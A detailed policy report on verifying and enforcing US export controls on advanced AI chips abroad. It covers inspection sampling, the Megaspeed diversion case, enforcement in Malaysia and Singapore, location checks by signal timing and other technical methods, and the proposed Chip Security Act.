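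The research firm Synergy counted 1,136 very large data centres worldwide at the end of 2024, with a little over half of the capacity in the United States. If 500 of them are abroad and BIS uses a tenth of 1,200 yearly checks on data centres, it could visit each site about once every four years. Many of those sites have few advanced chips, but Synergy's count also leaves out smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and checkers often know the least about these companies.

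The number of visits BIS makes may overstate its capacity to inspect data centres. An officer can inspect one machine tool in an afternoon, but properly checking 10,000 chips takes several people a few days, or longer if the operator's records are poor.

The November 2026 rule adds to the work, because deliveries to most companies in the five countries now need licences. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not shown how much diversion the new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of the older rules. The criticism is fair, because a licence condition that nobody checks mainly restrains companies that would have complied anyway.

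To get more from its visits, BIS should prioritise data centres whose import records don't match their chip reports over those that have merely gone four years without a visit. It should also choose a few sites at random, because visiting only suspicious sites would not show how common violations are among the rest.

Chip makers do some checks that BIS doesn't have the staff to do. Fortune (2025), citing the Information, reported that Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Tom's Hardware later reported that Nvidia had sent inspectors to customers in Asia, phoned others to check that their businesses were genuine, and shortened its list of authorised buyers. A supplier has better serial-number records than BIS and can refuse to sell more chips, but it loses revenue if it finds a problem with a large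 customer.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector does not have to see every chip. If a share *p* of the chips on a list is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of a data centre's chips are missing and an inspector checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The inspector therefore has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one missing. The size of the data centre makes little difference. With exactly 100 chips missing from 10,000, the chance is 95.3%.

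Smaller losses need much larger samples:

| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 300 chips in a random sample are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the fleet is missing. In a fleet of 100,000 H200s, almost 1,000 chips could still be missing, which is more than the 757 that an operator can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

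The calculation assumes that the list is complete. In Johor, the operator's report omitted the 280 missing chips, so an inspector who sampled from the 9,640 chips in that report would find every chip in the sample, however large the sample was. If the inspector instead sampled from the maker's serial numbers, excluding servers still in transit, about 2.8% of the chips on the list would be missing. A sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one missing chip.

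The inspector also has to choose which chips to check, preferably on the day, and find each one. A sealed box with the right label does not count as a chip. If the operator chooses the chips, or says that a room is closed for maintenance, the 95% figure is no longer valid.

Inspectors commonly save time by picking a few servers and checking every chip inside them, but this is less likely to detect missing chips if whole servers were removed. Reading all eight chips in 38 servers covers 304 chips. If 1% of the servers are gone, however, the inspector has looked for only 38 servers, and the chance of picking a missing one is about 32%. If the same number of chips had been removed one at a time from different servers, the chance would be about 96%. Whole servers are easier to sell, so an inspector should plan for the first case and look for 300 different servers.

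Inspecting 300 servers at five minutes each takes 25 hours. Two people could do it in a day and a half if the operator has someone guide them to the right racks. Reading chip numbers through the operator's own management software is faster, but it makes the inspector rely on the operator again.

A missing chip calls for further inquiry, since it may be out for repair. If every chip is accounted for, inspectors know only that the chips were there during the visit. They still don't know where the chips will be next month, or who was using them over the network during the inspection. To identify the users, inspectors need the tenant records, and they should also select some tenants at random to check.

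### The Megaspeed inspections

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, is the best-known test of these methods. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), it has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, about 20 times BIS's annual budget. The US government, Nvidia and Megaspeed have all announced checks, but no public count covers all the chips.

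| Who checked | When | What they said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| BIS and Singapore's authorities | June 2025 | They visited and interviewed an executive, but gave no chip count |
| Nvidia | By mid-November 2025 | The chips were where they should be |
| Nvidia | By mid-December 2025 | It had identified "substantially" all of them |
| A US law firm hired by Megaspeed | Announced November 2026 | It would count the chips |

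The official account comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

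The agents acted in roughly the right order, because they had a reason to go and had asked for the supplier's records first. But the departments did not say how many chips the agents saw or which buildings they visited, so outsiders cannot tell whether the check succeeded.

Even the choice of Alice Huang as interviewee is puzzling. She had left Megaspeed in November 2023, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026), and Tan Yong Pong now signs as chairman and chief executive. Huang may have kept running the company without a formal post. Either way, inspectors should ask who makes the decisions and not rely on the company register alone.

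Nvidia staff who visited data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell-generation chips, a group that includes the B200 and GB300, according to Bloomberg reporting that Crypto News Navigator reposted. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The company would not say whether the chips in storage made up the difference.

Storage can be a reasonable explanation for chips that are not in use, since chips often arrive before a building has enough power for them. It is also easy to claim falsely, because a checker cannot tell from electricity use or customer traffic whether boxed chips exist. An inspector therefore has to open a random selection of boxes and record the serial numbers.

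Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises later Bloomberg findings that cast doubt on Nvidia's assurances. The count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed bought through its hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on those two operators.

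The 50,000 chips that were never on the list matter more than any mistake during a visit. They equal more than a third of Megaspeed's reported purchases, and inspectors cannot notice that a chip is missing if it was never listed. Nvidia's partners had sold the chips, so the records needed for a complete list were spread across several companies.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, which seems too many to be replacements. Server makers may have delivered machines they already had. If so, a chip maker's ban doesn't stop deliveries until its partners apply it too.

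Nvidia has also given different accounts of the ban. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. In the summer of 2026 its general counsel reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had ended the relationship because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had resisted attempts to examine some of the equipment, part of which was still in boxes. He could not say whether Nvidia had told Commerce about this at the time, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

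If Huang's account is right, the refusal was probably the most valuable thing Nvidia's inspectors learned, and BIS should have heard about it immediately. A supplier that inspects its customers needs a rule for when to report a refusal. Nvidia had an interest in keeping a customer worth billions. Stanciuc reports that its board has also opened an independent investigation after Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang.

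Tan, speaking for Megaspeed, says the company cooperated with BIS's inspections and takes its obligations seriously. That could be true even if staff turned away Nvidia's inspectors, who had no official powers.

Megaspeed's latest response is to have a US law firm lead a count of its chips, which CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census". The count would be useful if the firm started from the sellers' records and published the chips' serial numbers, their locations and its method. But Megaspeed is paying the firm, and a client can often keep its lawyers' findings confidential. The count will also come more than a year after the disputed deliveries. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so some chips may have moved for ordinary reasons.

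The courts will have to decide whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. When BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

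Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes reports of a rack of GB300 chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the rack, is investigating. The rack's serial number should identify the first buyer, which may or may not have been Megaspeed.

*Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that senators have asked why Commerce took so long to act and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. About 17 months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the listing. Prosecutors may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting a criminal case, but in the meantime an exporter searching the public lists would have found no warning about the company.

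### What Malaysia and Singapore check themselves

Host governments have powers that BIS lacks. Their police can search a warehouse, their customs officers can open a crate at the port, and their courts can order a bank or a freight company to hand over records. But they use these powers to enforce their own laws, which may not prohibit everything a US licence prohibits.

Singapore's authorities have concentrated on whether buyers deceived the companies that sold them servers. In early 2025 they announced a fraud investigation into servers that the minister K. Shanmugam said "may contain Nvidia chips", Fortune reported. In November 2026 they charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server had eight chips, that would be 7,336 chips.

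A fraud case can expose a false statement about where servers were going, but it is not a regular audit of data centres. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 31 October 2026 that its investigations into Megaspeed were continuing. The Straits Times has reported the ministry as saying that police investigating Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed. Whether anyone broke US export rules is a separate legal question.

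Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries. Customs officers there can compare imports with exports and with Malaysia's trade permits for AI chips. Those records should include legal re-exports but probably not smuggled ones, so the officers also need to visit the sites where the imported servers are supposed to be.

On 18 November 2026, Malaysia said that data centres must comply with US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The statement helps American inspectors who need permission to visit, but it doesn't specify who will check operators' compliance or how often. Malaysia also has a lot to lose from strict enforcement. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth.

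Malaysia could lose more if the United States stopped trusting its checks and refused licences for chips. Malaysia and BIS could reduce that risk by inspecting together, as BIS and Singapore did at Megaspeed. BIS would bring the licence conditions and the sellers' serial numbers, and Malaysian officers would bring the import records and the power to open a locked warehouse.

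## Technical checks on where chips are and how they are used

Technical checks can cover some of the time between inspections. Most recent work focuses on location because smuggling worries Congress most. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Checking what chips compute is harder, and none of these methods can show who owns a tenant.

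### Signed hardware identity

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. To identify a chip, a checker sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the checker uses the maker's records to confirm which chip produced the signature. A cheat can't replay an old signature because the number is new each time. Nvidia built this feature, called attestation, into the H100 and later chips mainly so that cloud customers could confirm they were using genuine hardware.

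A chip's signature is much harder to fake than a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the makers' labels and serial-number stickers. Asking for signatures would have exposed the replicas, which could not have produced any.

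Attestation costs little because the feature is already in the chips. An operator could run a script overnight to collect signatures from 10,000 chips, without having to rely on a sample as a physical count does. But the signatures would not show where the chips are, because they would look the same if the script collected them remotely from chips in Shenzhen.

Someone who extracts a chip's key can produce its signatures without the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than those on existing hardware. An owner who can reinstall an old version of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, may also be able to use a known flaw in that version to produce false answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)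 judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough.

Researchers are also studying whether small physical differences can identify a chip, as in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). A fingerprint could help expose a copied key, because the thief would also have to imitate the chip's behaviour.

### Location by signal delay

To check location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. The chip can therefore be no further away than

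greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and equipment takes time. Suppose a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from a landmark in Singapore. The delays might build up like this:

| What the time includes | Round trip | Greatest possible distance |
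|---|---|---|
| Light in a straight fibre | 3.1 ms | 310 km |
| A real cable route of 450 km | 4.5 ms | 450 km |
| The same route, with 1.5 ms in routers | 6 ms | 600 km |
| The same, with 4 ms for the chip to sign | 10 ms | 1,000 km |
| The same, but with 40 ms to sign | 46 ms | 4,600 km |

The 1,000 km limit rules out China, since Hainan, the nearest province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. It also narrowly excludes Myanmar, another D:5 country, whose nearest point is about 1,100 km away. The 4,600 km limit cannot rule out China because Beijing falls within it.

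A checker can reduce the signing problem in two ways. If this model of chip never takes less than 3 milliseconds to sign, the checker can subtract those 3 milliseconds from the 10, which lowers the limit to 700 km. Alternatively, the chip can prepare secret values in advance, use them to answer the timed challenge immediately, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards. A computer near the landmark couldn't answer early for the chip, because it wouldn't know the secret values.

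Even a 700 km radius around Singapore covers most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so the result doesn't show which country the chip is in. A second landmark would help. If one in Kuala Lumpur showed that the chip was within 100 km, the chip would have to be in Malaysia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes combining several landmarks in this way and checking the result against the route the data took. It also considers satellite links, but chip owners would probably have to install antennas.

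Congestion and detours only add time, so a landmark should send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip hasn't gone far, as long as the key is still inside it, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved.

### Measured accuracy

Engineers have built a basic version of this check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Few measurements on AI chips have been published, and their results are much less precise than calculations suggest is possible.

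*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used timings to check the location of a cloud GPU. Of 48 reference points at known locations, 30 gave usable timings. The tightest distance limit from these timings was 3,168 km. The timings were consistent with the GPU's true location and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world.

This would expose an operator that claimed a chip was on the wrong continent. It would not be enough in Southeast Asia, because the area within 3,168 km of Singapore includes Hainan, Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Landmarks closer to the data centre should do better, but someone has to install them. A checker also needs to verify the landmarks, because one of 169 reference machines recorded a time that was impossibly fast for its registered location, and its owner had probably registered the wrong place.

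Researchers have located ordinary internet servers with median errors below 100 km. But these methods estimate how far away a server probably is rather than the farthest it could be, and a smuggler can exploit the difference. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes one earlier method, in which landmarks send signals to each other to learn how delay usually grows with distance. If a 15-millisecond delay usually means 1,000 km, the method will place a chip with that delay about 1,000 km away. A smuggler with a private, direct cable could produce the same delay with the chip 1,500 km away.

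For export controls, a checker should therefore use the physical limit to clear a chip and treat the best guess only as a lead. But the limit assumes that signals travel through fibre, at 200 km per millisecond. Radio signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler who built a chain of radio relays could keep a chip farther away than the limit allows, though this would be a lot of work for a few servers.

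### Evasion and silent chips

A smuggler could also break into a landmark and change its timings, or steal a chip's key and use it to answer from a computer in the approved country. Avellar and Grunewald suggest more landmarks near high-risk countries and a central register of each chip's intended location. More landmarks make a compromised one easier to spot but don't help much against a stolen key, because the computer using it is in the approved country.

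Switching the chip off is even easier. A boxed chip has no power and can't respond, so this method would not have shown whether Megaspeed's chips were really in storage. It also doesn't detect thefts between the factory and the data centre until the chips fail to come online.

Before the checks begin, the programme needs a rule for chips that stop responding. For example, an operator could have seven days to bring a chip back online or explain why it is offline, after which an inspector could ask to see it. At a site of 10,000 chips, repairs are a likely explanation if 40 stop responding in different weeks, but an inspector should visit if 40 from the same five servers stop on the same night.

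*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that signal timing backed by physical inspections is the best available approach. It rejects alternatives including video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, Tavenner reports, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This is good evidence for using timing as the everyday check, but inspectors are still needed because a suspicious delay doesn't establish where the chip is.

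### Cost, and who runs the servers

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure is less than 0.3% of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips. Their source is *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by IAPS, which also published Avellar and Grunewald's paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same report for a much lower total, less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, with several dozen landmarks. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The higher figures are safer for a budget, but they don't include the cost of inspectors to follow up the leads.

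Avellar and Grunewald want chip makers to run the landmarks. CSET prefers an independent organisation certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants one body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed make CSET's argument the stronger one. McGuire (2026) says in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the case illustrates the risks of leaving enforcement to private companies.

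### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) says the tool's data could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

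Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing software to check a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. The software is optional, so a smuggler would not install it, but an honest operator could use it to support its chip count, and a licence could require it.

*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they can still reach each other. This would reveal if someone had removed one server from a group. If a smuggler took the whole group, the machines would still pass this test, so at least one would also need a location check.

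### Seals, cameras and return requests

Inspectors can use seals for chips that can't respond to remote checks. An inspector records the serial numbers of the chips in a crate, closes the crate with a numbered seal that breaks if someone opens it, and photographs the seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the chips are probably still inside. Seals are cheap, and nuclear inspectors have used them for decades.

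Seals suit warehouses better than working data centres. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year and have to break a seal almost every week. The operator would need to report each opening, and an inspector couldn't tell a repair from a theft without checking the chip that came out.

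Cameras can cover a data centre's doors and aisles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose that each camera sign its footage with its own cryptographic key and stand in view of another camera. They also suggest adding laser scanners, because anyone faking the video would also have to fake the laser readings. The IAEA's cameras are not on general sale, so operators would have to use commercial ones. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not generally require any of these measures at data centres.

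A cheaper option is a live video call in which the inspector directs a member of staff around the building. AI can now generate convincing fake video, so the inspector might make faking harder by unexpectedly asking the staff member to open a particular server or hold up a code. Tavenner reports that CSET still found video checks too insecure to rely on.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking operators to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. BIS could lend a replacement while it examined each chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, but CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds. The deadline looks weak because a smuggled chip could be flown back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. However, the smuggler would have to get the chip through customs twice, and doing this for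 every request would be expensive and risky.

### Usage records

A location check can't show whether an operator has given a Chinese tenant too much computing power. To find that out, a checker needs the records of the scheduling software, which assigns chips to customers. Avellar and Grunewald call a review of these records a "compute provisioning audit". They consider it new to export controls, moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

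The checker can start by comparing the chip-hours a site can provide with the hours in its records. Suppose a site has 2,000 H200s, which provide 1,440,000 chip-hours over 30 days. The records assign 1,100,000 to named tenants and show 100,000 as idle or under repair. That leaves 240,000 hours unexplained, equivalent to about 333 chips running all month. Those hours might have gone to the operator's own projects or to a tenant missing from the customer list.

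The monthly total isn't enough to test the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, because a tenant that averages 500 H200s may have had 900 for a week. The checker needs the largest number of chips the tenant had available at any one time, including those reserved but left idle. Invoices can help, since tenants usually pay for reserved capacity.

The type of work matters for some licence conditions and for the recommender exemption. Training a large model and serving it to users often leave different traces:

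| Record | Training a large model | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | The same large group for days or weeks | A number that changes with demand |
| Network traffic | Mostly between servers | More to and from outside customers |
| Storage | Large copies of the model at regular intervals | Few large saved files |
| Power | High and fairly steady, with short dips | Often higher when users are awake |

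None of these signs is conclusive. Modern training often has a model generate millions of practice answers, which looks much like serving users. A company that serves customers in many time zones may have steady demand all night. Someone who knows what the checker is looking for could also add false traffic or run both kinds of work on the same chips.

A checker can still use the records to estimate the most computation a tenant could have put into a training run. A tenant with 2,000 H200s for 30 days, running at 40% of full 16-bit speed, could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. If the tenant says it trained a model using ten times as many operations, it must have used other chips, and the checker should ask where they were. The estimate can't confirm a tenant's claim that it did no training, because it is only an upper limit.

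Most cloud operators already keep scheduling and billing records, so checking them would mainly require an auditor's time and access. But the operator could edit the records before showing them to anyone. Sending a copy to an independent organisation every hour would make later changes easy to detect, but it would not help detect entries that were false when first recorded.

Counting operations inside the chip would make the operator's records less important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. Even a perfect counter would measure only how much computing was done, so a checker would still have to find out whose work it was and what it was for.

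### Power and satellite evidence

Electricity records are useful because the power company meters a site's consumption independently of the operator. They can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips the site can run at once. Suppose a data centre can draw 20 megawatts and uses 1.3 watts in total for every watt that reaches its servers, with most of the extra 0.3 watts going to cooling. That leaves about 15.4 megawatts for servers, enough to run about 12,300 H200s at full load if each eight-chip server uses 10 kilowatts. If the operator claims to be running 20,000 at full load, either that claim or one of the power figures is wrong.

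The records are less useful for finding a few missing servers, as the Johor example showed, than for checking whether a large delivery is in use. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would need about 33 megawatts before cooling. If no Megaspeed site showed an increase of that size, most of the chips were not running there and could have been in storage in Malaysia or in use in Shanghai.

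Power readings taken every few minutes can also support the usage records. If an operator says its site serves only local office workers, the site should use less power at three in the morning. But one meter often covers many tenants, and their combined use can hide each tenant's pattern.

Satellite images can show whether a supposed data centre has been built, how many cooling units it has and how large its electrical substation is. The research group Epoch AI uses such images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of large data centres. A checker can buy a detailed image for hundreds or a few thousand dollars without asking the operator or the host government. However, images can't identify the chips, and an office block with a small server room may look ordinary.

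### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two related bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

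As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and a day later The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included all three chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package.

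The other two bills would do less for verification. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.

The March version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism had to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Commerce could choose the method, such as signal timing or periodic audits. If the final law keeps the one-year limit and the president signs it in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027.

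Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. This matters because an operator that knows the date can bring chips back before the audit. Commerce could fix this when it writes the rules.

The March wording covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it appears to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. Commerce could cover some of these by making location checks a condition of the owner's next licence.

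### The objections

The chip industry's first objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia did not put this in writing or confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites another Nvidia statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop". These statements and Nvidia's own product plans mostly answer the claim that nobody can build the software, but they don't show that it would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

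Security is a more serious concern. Nvidia argues that back doors and remote off switches would give hackers a way into its chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that checking location by signal timing needs neither feature, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require them. That is true of the design, but new firmware can still contain mistakes. A location check should therefore be unable to access customers' data or change how the chip works, and outside experts should test it before Commerce requires it.

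Customers also worry about privacy. They may not want an American company or agency to know where they keep their chips, and a tool that also collected usage data could reveal business secrets. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies, not the government, would prove that the chips are in authorised places. Sites with no internet connection could be audited instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a stronger protection, with the chip reporting only that it is inside the permitted area. This would satisfy a licence that names a country, but an investigator looking for a missing chip would want more detail.

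Chinese officials suspect that American chips contain hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. Publishing the location software's code would help allay this suspicion, but a buyer would still have to confirm that the chip runs only that code. Location checks would also be less useful for H200s that BIS has approved for China, because they could not distinguish a shop's servers from those of an army laboratory in the same city.

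According to Transformer, Nvidia sees location verification mainly as a question of trust, since customers abroad who fear tracking may buy from someone else. Trade groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 that the requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes the opposite commercial argument, that verification lets American companies keep foreign markets that stricter controls would close. Both effects are plausible. A Malaysian operator that needs a licence may gladly accept a location check if it speeds up approval, but a German operator that needs no licence would bear the burden without that benefit.

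Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. Each company that handles a chip before anyone turns it on may have a different idea of its intended location. CSET's proposal for one body to track intended locations would solve much of this problem if every reseller reported its sales.

A larger gap is that location checks don't show who uses the chips. McGuire writes that companies could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was a Singapore company, and that Alibaba had committed to being its main customer. Even a perfect location check would have found nothing wrong as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

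### Matching methods to conditions

Avellar and Grunewald recommend continuous signal timing, occasional video checks, and visits where something looks wrong. A checker can use the table to choose methods for a particular licence.

| Method | Status | Conditions it can help verify | Conditions it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hardware identity | In use for computer security | The listed chips exist and work | Location, tenants, type of work |
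| Signal timing | Prototypes; may become compulsory | Running chips are near a landmark and outside a banned country | Chips in boxes, tenants, type of work |
| Nvidia's location software | Optional; timing version in development | Probable country of chips whose owners install it | Chips without the software, tenants' ownership |
| Seals | In use for nuclear material | Stored chips have stayed in their crates | Anything about chips in use |
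| Cameras and video calls | Cameras in use for nuclear material; proposed for chips | Hardware is on site and nobody has removed it | Remote users, type of work |
| Return requests | Proposed | Selected chips are within reach of the approved site | Location of the other chips, tenants |
| Scheduling and billing records | Kept by most cloud operators; audits proposed | Computing power per tenant, likely training or serving | Tenants' real owners, purpose of the work |
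| Counting operations on the chip | Only studied | Total amount of computing | Who did the work and why |
| Electricity records | Available from power companies | Upper limit on chips running at a site | Small losses, stored chips, tenants |
| Satellite images | Available commercially | The site exists and has enough cooling and power equipment | Number and model of chips, tenants |

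## Why a deadline can pass without a public record

Someone without access to a data centre or its records can use few of these methods and has to rely on what the government and the operator publish, which may be nothing. BIS gave approved data centres until 15 January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. That deadline passed with no known public record of any operator meeting it, missing it or asking for more time.

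The conditions were still in force on paper in the published code as late as 26 August 2026. They are paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10, the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The same annex required a chip count every 1 February and 1 August. BIS also kept the older half-yearly reports, due every 15 January and 15 July. An operator approved by June 2025 would have owed BIS six reports by the end of August 2026, but no such report is public.

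### Who had to meet the January 2026 date

Hogan Lovells accurately described the date as the start of "baseline security obligations" for validated end users. A reader could easily mistake it for a deadline for AI data centres in general, but it applied to far fewer of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the duty on chip owners that applied for UVEU or NVEU status. An applicant had to certify that it would follow the three paragraphs "on or before January 15, 2026". The wording could make this the deadline for signing the certificate or for meeting the conditions. It is better read as the deadline for meeting the conditions, because BIS calls it a "delayed compliance date" elsewhere in the rule.

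A Malaysian data centre without VEU status therefore did not have to do anything by 15 January. Nor did a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with ordinary licences, unless those licences set the same date. Any operator that BIS had approved under the October 2024 version would not have signed the certificate, and one would have to check its approval letter to see whether the date applied.

The three paragraphs also applied to some companies outside the programme. BIS created a licence exception that let developers send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad without a licence. If the weights went outside the 19 favoured places, the recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one of them. The facility storing the weights also had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, "regardless of whether the facility is designated as a VEU". An American developer that kept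 a model on an American cloud company's servers in Brazil could have come under this rule. Under the same exception, BIS required chip exporters to collect a certificate from the recipient, but it did not require one for weights.

Even an operator that met every condition did not have to send BIS proof of its security by the deadline. It only had to make the assessor's yearly attestation available to BIS. The stock report due the same day covered chips, not security measures such as guards and passwords.

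### What could explain the silence

The best-documented explanation is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said eight months before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced it. Officials therefore had no reason to ask operators for evidence, and operators had little reason to pay an assessor. Some operators may still have met the conditions, since a large cloud company might already have had most of the required security in place for its American government customers.

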